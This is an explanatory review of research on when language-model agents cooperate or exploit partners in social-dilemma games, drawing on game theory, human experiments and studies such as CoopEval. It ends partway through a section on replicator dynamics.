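# What Makes Language Model Agents Cooperate or Exploit: Time Horizon, Memory, Reputation, Observability and Punishment

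## The games, the agents and the three explanations

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if nobody cooperates. A player cooperates by taking an action that reduces their own payoff but benefits the others by more, and defects by serving their own payoff at the others' expense. Economists, psychologists and biologists have long used these games to study when self-interested individuals help one another, and researchers have recently begun to have language models play them. A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that responds to the text it receives. It becomes an agent when its responses count as actions, such as a bid, a purchase or a move in a game. Companies already sell agents that shop and negotiate for people, which is why Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality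 but diverge on cooperation*, treats their conduct in these games as an economic matter.

Language models cooperate in some versions of a game and exploit their partners in others. Explaining the difference requires knowing how the games work, how a model plays them, and what an experimenter can change.

### Four games

The prisoner's dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that many studies use, the points are as follows (the player's own first, then the partner's):

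| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In its general form, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) allows any four payoffs in which the temptation to defect alone (here 5) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which exceeds the "punishment" for mutual defection (1), which exceeds the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator (0). The "punishment" is only the result of both players defecting, and neither gives up any payoff to inflict it. Many authors also require the reward to be at least the average of the temptation and sucker payoffs.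 This game meets that condition, since two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 2.5 a round, less than the 3 they would get by cooperating.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players receives an endowment e and puts some amount c into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, larger than 1 but smaller than N, and divides it equally. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, write player i's payoff as

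π_i = (e − c_i) + α(c_1 + … + c_N)/N.

*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, a study of human volunteers, used groups of four players with 20 units each and multiplied their contributions by 1.6. Each contributed unit returns only 0.4 to its contributor. If all four players contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps their 20 units and the others contribute theirs, the free-rider ends with 44 and the others with 24.

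In the trust game the players have different roles. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which player one has already given player two $1 and must decide whether to hand over another $4. Player two's business quadruples the money it receives, and player two decides, without seeing player one's choice, whether to split the proceeds equally or keep them all. If player one invests the $4, each player ends with $10 if player two splits, while player two gets $20 and player one nothing if player two keeps everything. If player one holds back, player one ends with $6 if player two splits and $4 if not. Only player two earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. Player one earns more by investing if player two will split, so the only reason to hold back is fear that player two won't.

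The donation game is the simplest of the four. Cooperating means taking a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. If c is 1 and b is 2, two donors net 1 each, a lone donor loses 1 while the partner gains 2, and two players who don't donate get 0. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* points out that this is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is the donation game with these values and one point added to every payoff. The 5, 3, 1, 0 version of the prisoner's dilemma is not a donation game, because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, whereas in a donation game it always saves exactly c. Researchers who study reputation often let only one player act while onlookers revise their opinion of that player, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity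 under imperfect information* describes.

### How a language model plays

A model plays by responding to a prompt. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) prints its prompt in full. The prompt lists the four outcomes and their points, the 70% chance of another round, and both players' actions in up to ten recent rounds. It also includes an instruction to consider what the opponent will probably do and which action best serves the model's long-run interest. The model writes its reasoning and ends with a line naming its action. The experimenter's software reads that line, adds the round to the record and sends a new prompt.

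Nothing else carries over from round to round. An agent's "memory" in these experiments is the text of the record, and its history length is the number of past rounds it shows. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this directly in *The Memory Curse*. They kept the prompt's length fixed but replaced the real history with invented rounds of cooperation, and cooperation largely recovered.

Prompts for the same game differ in ways that affect how to interpret a model's choices. Tewolde and colleagues label the moves A0 and A1, to avoid revealing words like "cooperate", and instruct each model to maximize its total points. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately state no goal. A model that defects when told to maximize its points may be following instructions, so its defection is weaker evidence of selfishness than it would be without them. Some prompts also suggest strategies. The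 one in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) tells the model to think about patterns such as tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. If the model then plays tit-for-tat, it may be following the suggestion rather than working out the strategy's merits itself.

### Five features of a game

The time horizon is how long the players believe the game will last. A prompt can announce a known final round, or it can give a continuation probability, δ, the chance after each round that another follows. A game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is a little over three rounds at 70%, five at 80% and a hundred at 99%. The longer the horizon, the more future payoff a player puts at stake by defecting now. The stated horizon can differ from the real one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues ran every game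 for thirty rounds, but a game with a true 70% chance of continuing would last that long only about once in 31,000 attempts. An agent that notices how the game keeps going would therefore expect a different horizon from one that trusts the stated odds.

Partner memory is what an agent can see of its current partner's earlier moves towards it. It makes direct reciprocity possible, which means treating a partner according to how that partner has treated you. Showing an agent more past rounds doesn't by itself give it partner memory. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed their agents five past rounds but shuffled the players' names each time, so an agent could see how the group had behaved but couldn't track any one member.

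With reputation, the record covers how the partner has treated others, so an agent can treat the partner accordingly. This is called indirect reciprocity. In Tewolde and colleagues' prompts, an agent that meets the same players repeatedly reads a log of their shared rounds. When partners rotate, it reads what Agent #10 did to Agent #9, for example, and in one variant also what Agent #9 had done before that. The extra history lets the agent distinguish a defection against a habitual defector from other defections.

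Observability is whether current or future partners will see the agent's own action. It is easily confused with reputation because public records usually provide both. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, separated the two in single-round games with strangers. They varied the stranger's public score, which the agent could use to judge its partner, from −5 to +5. Separately, they told the agent either that its own move would be recorded for future opponents, which gave it a reason to care how they would judge it, or that the move was anonymous.

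Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, a player can spend 1 token to reduce another player's payoff by 3. This makes free-riding less profitable but creates a second dilemma, because everyone benefits when free-riders are punished and each player would rather someone else paid for it. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can also retaliate by ceasing to cooperate, but this isn't costly punishment, because defecting earns the retaliator more in that round than cooperating would.

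### Exploitation and self-protection

Most studies report a cooperation rate, the share of choices that were cooperative. This rate does not distinguish between two kinds of defection. Exploitation is defection against a partner who is cooperating or is expected to. Defensive defection protects the player from a partner who is expected to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, both are the same action and differ only in what the partner does or is expected to do.

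Two agents can have the same cooperation rate even if one exploits a cooperative partner and the other only stops being exploited. In one of Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games, a reasoning model (one trained to write out long reasoning before it answers) met an opponent that cooperated in every round. The model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected for the remaining twenty-three. Its cooperation rate was 23%, and with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it collected 136 points to its partner's 21. An agent that played the same moves against an opponent that always defects would also have a rate of 23%, but it would end with 23 points to its opponent's 58.

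The remedy is to split the cooperation rate by what the partner did. Affonso computes how often a model cooperates after its partner has cooperated and, separately, how often after its partner has defected. Jung and colleagues compare an agent's cooperation after a mutually cooperative round with its cooperation after a round in which only the agent cooperated. A large drop indicates retaliation, and no drop indicates an agent that others can exploit. In the trust game, the roles already help make this distinction. Player one cannot exploit anyone by holding back, because holding back against a partner who would share earns $6 instead of $10.

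Even split rates leave some cases unclear, because explaining a defection depends on the model's expectations as well as its actions. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues' model played against tit-for-tat, mutual defections accumulated in the visible record, and the model increasingly inferred that its opponent always defects. Given that mistaken inference, continuing to defect was self-protection, but a single cooperative move would have returned the opponent to cooperation. In a one-shot game there are no earlier moves to go by, and a defection may be an attempt to get the 5 or to avoid the 0.

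### Three explanations, and how to tell them apart

A model that cooperates in one game and defects in another may be tracking incentives, choosing whatever the payoffs and rules reward and changing when they change. It may instead have a disposition, a tendency of that particular model that persists across different games, wordings and incentives. Affonso calls such profiles "strategic personalities" and attributes them mainly to how each developer trains its models. Or the model may be retrieving cues, reacting to what the text resembles without working out the incentives. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models retrieve cues in famous games, because the solutions appear so often in textbooks and exam answers that a model can reproduce them without computing them.

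Reading a model's reasoning does not settle whether it chose a move because it recognized the game or because it calculated the payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues reproduce an answer from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to a prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels. The model first remarks that this is a classic prisoner's dilemma, then derives its expected payoff step by step, finds that any probability of cooperating lowers it, and defects. Either recognition or calculation alone would have led it to defect, so experiments are needed to tell them apart.

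One way is to change the incentives and keep the wording. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) lists payoffs that would work for this. In its prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 5 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, while defecting earns 10 and 3. In a companion game called Harmony, cooperating earns 10 and 3, while defecting earns 5 and 2. If an experimenter replaces the first set of payoffs with the second, an agent that tracks incentives should switch from defecting to cooperating. An agent that responds to the familiar wording, or is simply disposed to cooperate, should not change. Scaling the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma up and down, as *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) does, is not a test of this kind, because it alters the stakes but gives a points-maximizer no reason to play differently. To rule out recall of well-known examples, an experimenter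 can also draw new payoffs at random, as *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does when training models to compute solutions.

Other studies do the reverse, changing the wording and keeping the incentives. In an early example from 2023, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari compared models' grasp of a game's structure with their sensitivity to its setting, such as diplomacy or a casual friendship. *Same Game, Different Story* estimates, using rates published by others, that a story about sharing with friends raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points over a business story with the same payoffs. When *GT-HarmBench* (2026) removed all context but the payoffs from 490 prisoner's dilemmas, models chose the self-interested move about 91% of the time.

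These effects are large for wording that doesn't change the payoffs, but not all of them suggest cue retrieval. The word "friend" suggests future meetings, so an agent that cooperates more after reading it may be responding to an incentive the experimenter didn't intend. A change of wording can also prompt better calculation. Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding agents that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. With the same payoffs, one reasoning model began to distinguish much more sharply between generous and extortionate partners, apparently because the reminder made it attend to its incentives. The cleanest wording tests therefore disguise the game without adding a hint. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote tic-tac-toe and Nim with equivalent but unfamiliar rules and found that models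 could often adapt their play. Neither game is a social dilemma, but the result is evidence against the view that models only recite.

Finally, an experimenter can keep the wording and incentives the same and change the model. Affonso gave 25 models the same games in the same words, and their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, so something in the models must explain the spread. The models may have different dispositions, or some may be better at working out which choice scores highest. A model's tendency counts as a disposition only if it persists when the game and the wording change.

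The explanations can also combine, as in tit-for-tat. A model that always plays this fixed policy has a disposition in the full sense, but its moves depend on its partner. It cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, so over a few games it will look exactly like an agent that follows its incentives. The same is true of grim trigger, the policy of cooperating until the partner defects once and defecting ever after. A known final round distinguishes both policies from an agent that follows its incentives. If the partner has cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat and grim trigger still cooperate in that round, while an agent that tracks its own payoff defects to get the 5.

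## What game theory and experiments with people predict

A player who cares only about their own payoff defects in a known final round, because the partner has no later round in which to respond. Game theorists extend this reasoning to earlier rounds through backward induction. Suppose two such players will meet exactly ten times in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both expect defection in round ten whatever happens before it, so cooperating in round nine cannot earn them a better round ten, and they defect in round nine as well. The same argument applies to round eight and every earlier round. If each player trusts the other to reason this way, the only outcome is defection in every round.

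That trust matters because a player who knows that the partner follows grim trigger should cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. This earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout and 14 for defecting throughout. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) discusses a 1982 model by Kreps and colleagues in which even a small proportion of cooperative players makes it worthwhile for a fully rational player to cooperate until almost the end. A self-interested player may therefore cooperate early in a game of known length, but not in the final round.

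### When another round may always follow

A game with a continuation probability has no final round from which cooperation could start to unravel, so whether cooperation pays depends on δ. Let T, R, P and S stand for the temptation, reward, "punishment" and sucker payoffs. Against grim trigger, a player who always cooperates expects a total of

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A player who defects at once gets T in that round and P in every later one, for an expected total of

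T + δP/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 50%. At a continuation probability of 70%, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting about 7.3. At 30%, cooperating is worth about 4.3 and defecting about 5.4.

Grim trigger is the harshest response to defection available in this game, so below the threshold no threat of future defection can sustain constant mutual cooperation. Above the threshold, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but it is one of many. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than they could guarantee for themselves. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium however high δ is, because a player whose partner will always defect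 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A player who defects when δ is 90% may therefore be responding correctly to the incentives but expecting the partner to defect.

To allow for that pessimism, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use a stricter threshold. They consider a player who thinks the partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect always, and who must choose between the same two strategies. If the partner plays grim trigger, choosing it too gains (R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − P) over always defecting. If the partner always defects, it loses P − S, in the first round only. The gain is at least as large as the loss when

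δ ≥ 1 − (R − P)/(T − S),

which is 0.6 for these payoffs. Above this level economists call cooperation risk-dominant. The sucker payoff plays no part in the first threshold but matters here, because the player might be cooperating with a defector.

The same comparison shows how confident a player must be in the partner. When δ is 70%, grim trigger is the better choice if the partner is more than 27% likely to play it too. When δ is 90%, that threshold drops to about 6%. The threshold is also about 6% in a game of exactly ten rounds, because a game with a δ of 90% lasts ten rounds on average. By this measure, cooperation is equally attractive at the start of both games, even though backward induction rules it out only in the game with a fixed length.

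### How people respond to the horizon

Raising δ makes the future more valuable, but it also makes the game longer, and people might simply cooperate more in longer games. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two effects in an experiment with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who played for money. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued, with a chance of 50% or 75%. In the other half, games lasted exactly two or four rounds, the average lengths of the random games. Both halves also included single-round games, and no two students met in more than one game. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in each round of the longer games, leaving out each student's first three:

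| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **75% chance of another round** | 46 | 41 | 39 | 35 |
| **Exactly four rounds** | 35 | 22 | 19 | 11 |

About 10% cooperated in single-round games, so students in the last of four rounds behaved much as if they were meeting only once. The gap in the first round suggests they anticipated the end of the game.

Dal Bó also ran the 50% games with two sets of payoffs whose thresholds were on either side of 0.5, at about 0.54 and 0.45. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and in 19% with the second. This is strong evidence that the players tracked incentives, because the payoffs changed only slightly and nothing else in the game changed.

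Across a larger set of experiments, the thresholds are better at predicting which games produce more cooperation than at predicting how much they produce. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants. By their seventh repeated game, participants cooperated in the first round 49% of the time where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium and 14% where it was not. The rates were 56% where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. Rates still varied widely above both thresholds, and were high only where cooperating was the better choice even for players who seriously doubted that their partners would cooperate.

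People also need practice before the horizon has its full effect. Some early experiments found that δ made little difference, which Dal Bó and Fréchette attribute largely to participants playing only one repeated game under each set of conditions. For the payoffs in one of those experiments, they estimate that raising δ from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation in the opening round by about 14 percentage points in a participant's first repeated game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), participants each played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined to low levels as they gained experience.

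Participants learn partly from how other people play. In the pooled data, those whose previous partner had opened with cooperation were 12 points more likely to open with it themselves, usually with someone new. A previous game of fifteen rounds instead of five also raised opening cooperation by about 6 points, although most participants whom Dal Bó asked could work out the average length from the stated odds. A language model that plays one game from a fresh prompt hasn't had this practice, so people in their first game are probably the fairer comparison.

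Practice also brings play closer to backward induction, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one, in which students played up to 30 games of either four or eight rounds. In the eight-round games with payoffs favourable to cooperation, cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90%, while cooperation in the last round became rare. Students learned to cooperate until a certain round and to defect from then on. Excluding defections in round one, the most common round for a first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played. When the researchers fitted a learning model to these choices and simulated 1,000 games, cooperation was still declining but had not disappeared from the early rounds.

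The length of a game seems to affect cooperation mainly by changing how much cooperation could earn. Another popular explanation is that people cooperate in longer games because they struggle to reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing eight-round games with harsh payoffs and four-round games with mild ones. They chose the payoffs so that grim trigger required the same confidence in the partner in both. Opening cooperation was similar, mostly between 40% and 60%, even though backward induction takes four more steps in the longer game.

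The evidence on groups is weaker. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite a public goods experiment by Lugovskyy and colleagues (2015) in which contributions were no higher when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed. However, contributions fell more steeply between the first and last rounds when the length was fixed.

Unlike these experiments, *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) tested how well people do when they know exactly how their partner will play. The researchers told participants that they were playing a computer program that followed grim trigger, and explained the strategy. With the payoffs used, the best policy was to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below. Among the university students in the main experiment, cooperation in the first round rose from 10% when δ was 0.1 to 76% when it was 0.7, but only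 2% of the students made the best choice in every round of every game. About half cooperated at least once after their own defection had made the program defect for the rest of the game, which could only lose them points. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently guessing that the game was about to end.

People as a group respond to the incentives created by the time horizon, even though nearly every individual makes mistakes. A language model's occasional errors are therefore weak evidence that it ignores incentives.

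### What players need to remember

Direct reciprocity requires little memory. Tit-for-tat uses only the partner's last move. Grim trigger needs only both players' last moves, because a player who cooperates only after mutual cooperation will never resume once either side has defected. Older rounds may help a player work out what kind of partner they face. Otherwise, if the partner reacts only to the last round, a self-interested player can ignore them. Theory therefore gives no general reason to expect a longer record to make players less cooperative.

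How the partner responds to past moves matters more. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as the other player cooperates again, so a player loses fewer points by exploiting it than by exploiting grim trigger. Against tit-for-tat, a player can alternate between defecting and cooperating, collecting 5 points, then 0, then 5 again. Over each pair of rounds, steady cooperation is worth 3 + 3δ and alternation is worth 5, so alternation scores higher whenever δ is below two-thirds. When δ is 60%, a player does best by cooperating with grim trigger but exploiting tit-for-tat. An experimenter therefore needs to consider both δ and the partner's strategy when judging whether an agent is choosing well.

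People mostly use simple strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates from 17 sets of experimental conditions and found that in 15 of them, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together accounted for most participants' strategies. Unconditional cooperation was rare. Breitmoser (2015) argues that most experienced participants randomize after the first round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that five fixed strategies, including these three, match 84% of experienced participants' play in games lasting more than one round.

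People cooperate much more when they keep the same partner. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Duffy and Ochs in which every game had a 90% continuation probability. Participants who kept the same partner cooperated 55% of the time, while those who got a new partner at random after every round cooperated 6% of the time. Cooperation is still possible when players can't keep track of their partners. A player who suffers a defection can start defecting against everyone, and if others do the same, the original defector eventually suffers too. In *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Camera and Casari found that anonymous participants who interacted indefinitely could sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing one another raised it significantly.

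### Reputation and being seen

When partners keep changing, the reward for cooperating has to come from third parties. Take the donation game, with its cost c and benefit b, and suppose that everyone plays donor and recipient equally often, always with someone new, and that donors help unless they know that the recipient has refused to help others. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation. A player who always helps pays c and receives b, for a net gain of b − c. A player who never helps receives b only from donors who don't know about it, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Helping is the better policy when b − c > (1 − q)b, or

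q > c/b.

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, players must know each other's reputations more than half the time for reputation to support cooperation. The grim-trigger threshold for the same game is also c/b, but it applies to the chance that fixed partners meet again rather than the chance that others know a player's past.

In this calculation, a player has a reason to help because others may learn of it. A player whose action will stay secret should refuse, however generous the recipient has been to others, because that generosity brings the player nothing. If players are self-interested, then, observability should have a strong effect on helping, and the recipient's reputation should matter only if treatment of the recipient affects the player's own reputation.

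*Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. In image scoring, a player's score rises by one each time they help and falls by one each time they refuse. Discriminating players help only those whose score is high enough.

The weakness of this rule is that it ignores whom a player refused. Someone who turns away a habitual defector loses a point, just as they would for turning away a generous stranger, and the next donor may refuse to help them as a result. A self-interested player whose moves are visible should therefore help defectors too. If everyone does that, defectors lose nothing by defecting. To avoid this, observers need to know both what a player did (first-order information) and the reputation of the person the player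 refused (second-order information). Under a rule called standing, refusing someone with a bad reputation does not damage one's own. Because theorists doubted simple scores, Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001) examined which of the two rules people follow in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*.

People respond to scores. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, had 79 participants decide whether to give money to others who could never return the favour directly. Those who received donations had higher scores than those who were refused. Russell and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation through Image Scoring*, repeated the experiment with six groups of ten. Recipients had scores about 0.9 points above their group's average, while those who were refused had scores about 0.5 points below it. Nine earlier variants of the experiment had produced the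 same main result.

In the replication, a second statistical method confirmed the result only when Russell and colleagues left out the 11 players who had always given or never given. They also could not reproduce the original study's finding that players with low scores discriminate more. Players with better scores did not finish with more money, but luck strongly affected earnings because the computer gave some players more chances to receive than others. The evidence that people reward a good reputation is therefore stronger than the evidence that having one increases earnings.

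A reputation from one game can sustain cooperation in another. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, built on an experiment they had published two years earlier, with 114 first-year students in groups of six. In public goods rounds, each student could put 2.50 Deutschmarks into a pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided among the group. In helping rounds, a student could pay 2.50 to give another student 4, after seeing how that student had behaved in both games. Contributions held steady over eight public goods rounds when the two kinds of round alternated, but declined when students played the eight public goods rounds first. In the alternating groups, students were more likely to refuse help to those who had refused to contribute.

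The experiment ended with four more public goods rounds. Contributions fell in about half of the groups, which were told there would be no more helping rounds, but not in the other groups, which were not told this. Everyone's decisions remained visible in both cases, so the difference came from whether the record could still be useful. In the 2004 study, students played public goods rounds under two names, only one of which carried their record into the helping game. They used different strategies under the two names, as expected of players who care about being seen by future partners.

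### Paying to punish

In a public goods game, withdrawing cooperation is an imprecise threat because it hurts contributors as well as free-riders. Costly punishment lets players target only the free-rider. In the four-player game with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token to every player, a player gains 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of everything. If each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, four cancel this gain, and any more make free-riding unprofitable. Partial free-riding takes less punishment to deter, since withholding five tokens gains only 3, which one punishment token cancels.

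With the same numbers, members are strongly tempted to leave the punishing to others. Suppose one member spends five tokens to punish a free-rider, who then contributes all 20 tokens in the next round. Every other member, including the punisher, gets 8 tokens more than before, 0.4 for each token contributed. The punisher is 3 tokens ahead after that round, but would be 8 ahead if someone else had punished the free-rider.

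If the groups change every round, punishers gain less, because a reformed free-rider's contributions go to strangers. If players know which round is last, self-interested players have no later contributions to gain by punishing in that round, so they don't punish and free-riders have no reason to contribute. By backward induction, self-interested players do not punish or contribute in any earlier round either.

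People punish defectors even when they earn nothing by it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) had groups play six public goods rounds without punishment and then six with it. Sigmund (2007), reviewing this research, reports that contributions fall without punishment and rise quickly towards 100% with it. This happens even when groups change between rounds and players know that they will never meet the same person twice, so punishers pay to improve somebody else's group. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment to negative emotions towards defectors, which the game's payoffs do not include.

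Self-interest explains why potential free-riders contribute when they face a real threat of punishment, but not why other people punish them at their own expense. An agent that cares only about its payoff should therefore contribute when it expects others to punish free-riding, but should never punish strangers itself. In a group made up entirely of such agents, nobody would punish, so the option to do so would not change how much they contribute.

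The rules also don't restrict punishment to free-riders. A player who expects to lose tokens for contributing has an extra reason to stop, so the power to punish helps only when players use it against those who contribute little. Reputation may make them more selective. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes an experiment in which participants preferred a group where they could both build a reputation and punish free-riders. They then punished rarely and mainly targeted the worst offenders. One likely reason is that punishing someone costs money, while refusing to help someone with a bad reputation saves the donor money.

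## One comparison of four ways to make cooperation pay

Earlier studies of artificial agents examined repeated play, reputation and other ways of making cooperation worthwhile one at a time, with different agents and payoffs, so it is hard to tell which works best. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and the games the same and changed only the rules around them.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasoned before answering and one that gave only its decision. These six played four social dilemmas. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, with the payoffs given earlier. The third was a public goods game in which three players each keep or contribute one unit and the multiplier is 1.5, so each contributed unit returns only half a unit to the player who gave it. In the fourth,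 the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. If both name $5, each earns $5, but a seller earns more by going $1 below the other's price than by matching it, so two sellers who reason this way end up at $2.

Every model played against every other model and a copy of itself, three times in each game under most of the rules. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total. Each prompt included an instruction to maximize the agent's own points. Agents gave a percentage for each action, and the software drew an action at random according to those percentages, because language models are poor at randomizing.

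### How the four arrangements work

In repetition, an agent keeps the same partners, is told there is an 80% chance of another round, and sees the moves from the last three rounds. But the researchers always ran 15 rounds and weighted each one by the chance that a game with those odds would have reached it. The first round therefore counts for about a fifth of the score, and the first five for just over two-thirds.

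Reputation uses the same odds and the same three rounds of history, but partners change at random after every round. The simpler version shows only the new partner's own rounds, while the fuller version also shows the records of that partner's past partners and of those partners' past partners.

Mediation and contracts apply to a game that the agents play only once. A mediator is a program that chooses an action for any player who delegates to it, depending on how many players delegate. Each agent proposes a mediator, the agents vote for the proposals they approve of, and the winner is used in the game. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns 1, the mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than defecting, because it earns 2 points instead of 1 if the other player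 also delegates and the same as defecting if the other player acts alone. A mediator that cooperated even for a lone delegator would be a bad design, because the other player could earn 3 points by defecting.

Agents propose and vote on contracts in the same way, but a contract sets a payment between the players for each action and takes effect only if everyone signs. If the contract makes a defector pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against another defector, defecting earns 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, while cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2. Cooperating is therefore better whatever the other player does. The software collects the payments, so no agent can sign and then refuse to pay.

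### What theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove one theorem for all four arrangements. It applies to any game that has a Nash equilibrium, the kind already described, and another outcome that every player would prefer. Under mediation or contracts, the players can obtain the preferred outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind in which nobody would gain by changing strategy at any point, even after somebody has deviated. They can also do so under repetition or the fuller version of reputation if δ is high enough.

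The proof has the same structure for all four mechanisms. Everyone cooperates, and if anyone deviates, everyone returns to the original equilibrium. With repetition, this is grim trigger. With reputation, players follow the standing rule and defect against anyone in bad standing. Applying that rule correctly requires the complete record, including the records of past partners. With mediation, the program defects unless everyone delegates. With contracts, each cooperator collects a large payment from every other player, and the payments cancel out if everyone cooperates.

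The agents in the experiment saw only three rounds. For shortened records, and for the simpler version of reputation, the proof establishes only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, which can depend on threats that no player would want to carry out. The theorem also does not show that players will reach the cooperative equilibrium. Everyone defecting and rejecting every contract is still an equilibrium under all four arrangements.

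### How the models played

The table puts the average payoffs on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation, simpler** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
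| **Reputation, fuller** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without any mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned first. They included Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cooperated in 69% of its choices in Affonso's repeated games of known length. GPT-4o was the only model to cooperate about half the time, but it still kept its unit in roughly 80% of public goods games. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) repeated the single-round prisoner's dilemma with nine models, most of them newer, and again all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

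Contracts led largely because of their results in the public goods game. They scored only slightly higher than repetition in the prisoner's dilemma, and repetition did better than contracts or mediation in the trust game. Repetition did badly in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the opening round.

In the trust game, the two players' payoffs add up to 20 whenever player one invests and to 8 whenever player one holds back, whatever player two does. A high average score therefore means that player one usually invested, but not that player two shared the proceeds, so exploitation could be common without lowering the average.

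### What happens when successful models spread

Companies and users may come to prefer whichever agents earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than others become more common. All six models start with equal shares. At each step the simulation works out what each model would earn on average against the current population, from the payoffs already recorded, and updates its share. If x_i is the share of model i and f_i its average payoff, the new share is

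x_i·e^(0.1·f_i) / (x_1·e^(0.1·f_1) + … + x_6·e^(0.1·f_6)).

A model that earns one point more than another gains about 10.5% on it at each step. The simulation ran for 1,000 steps.

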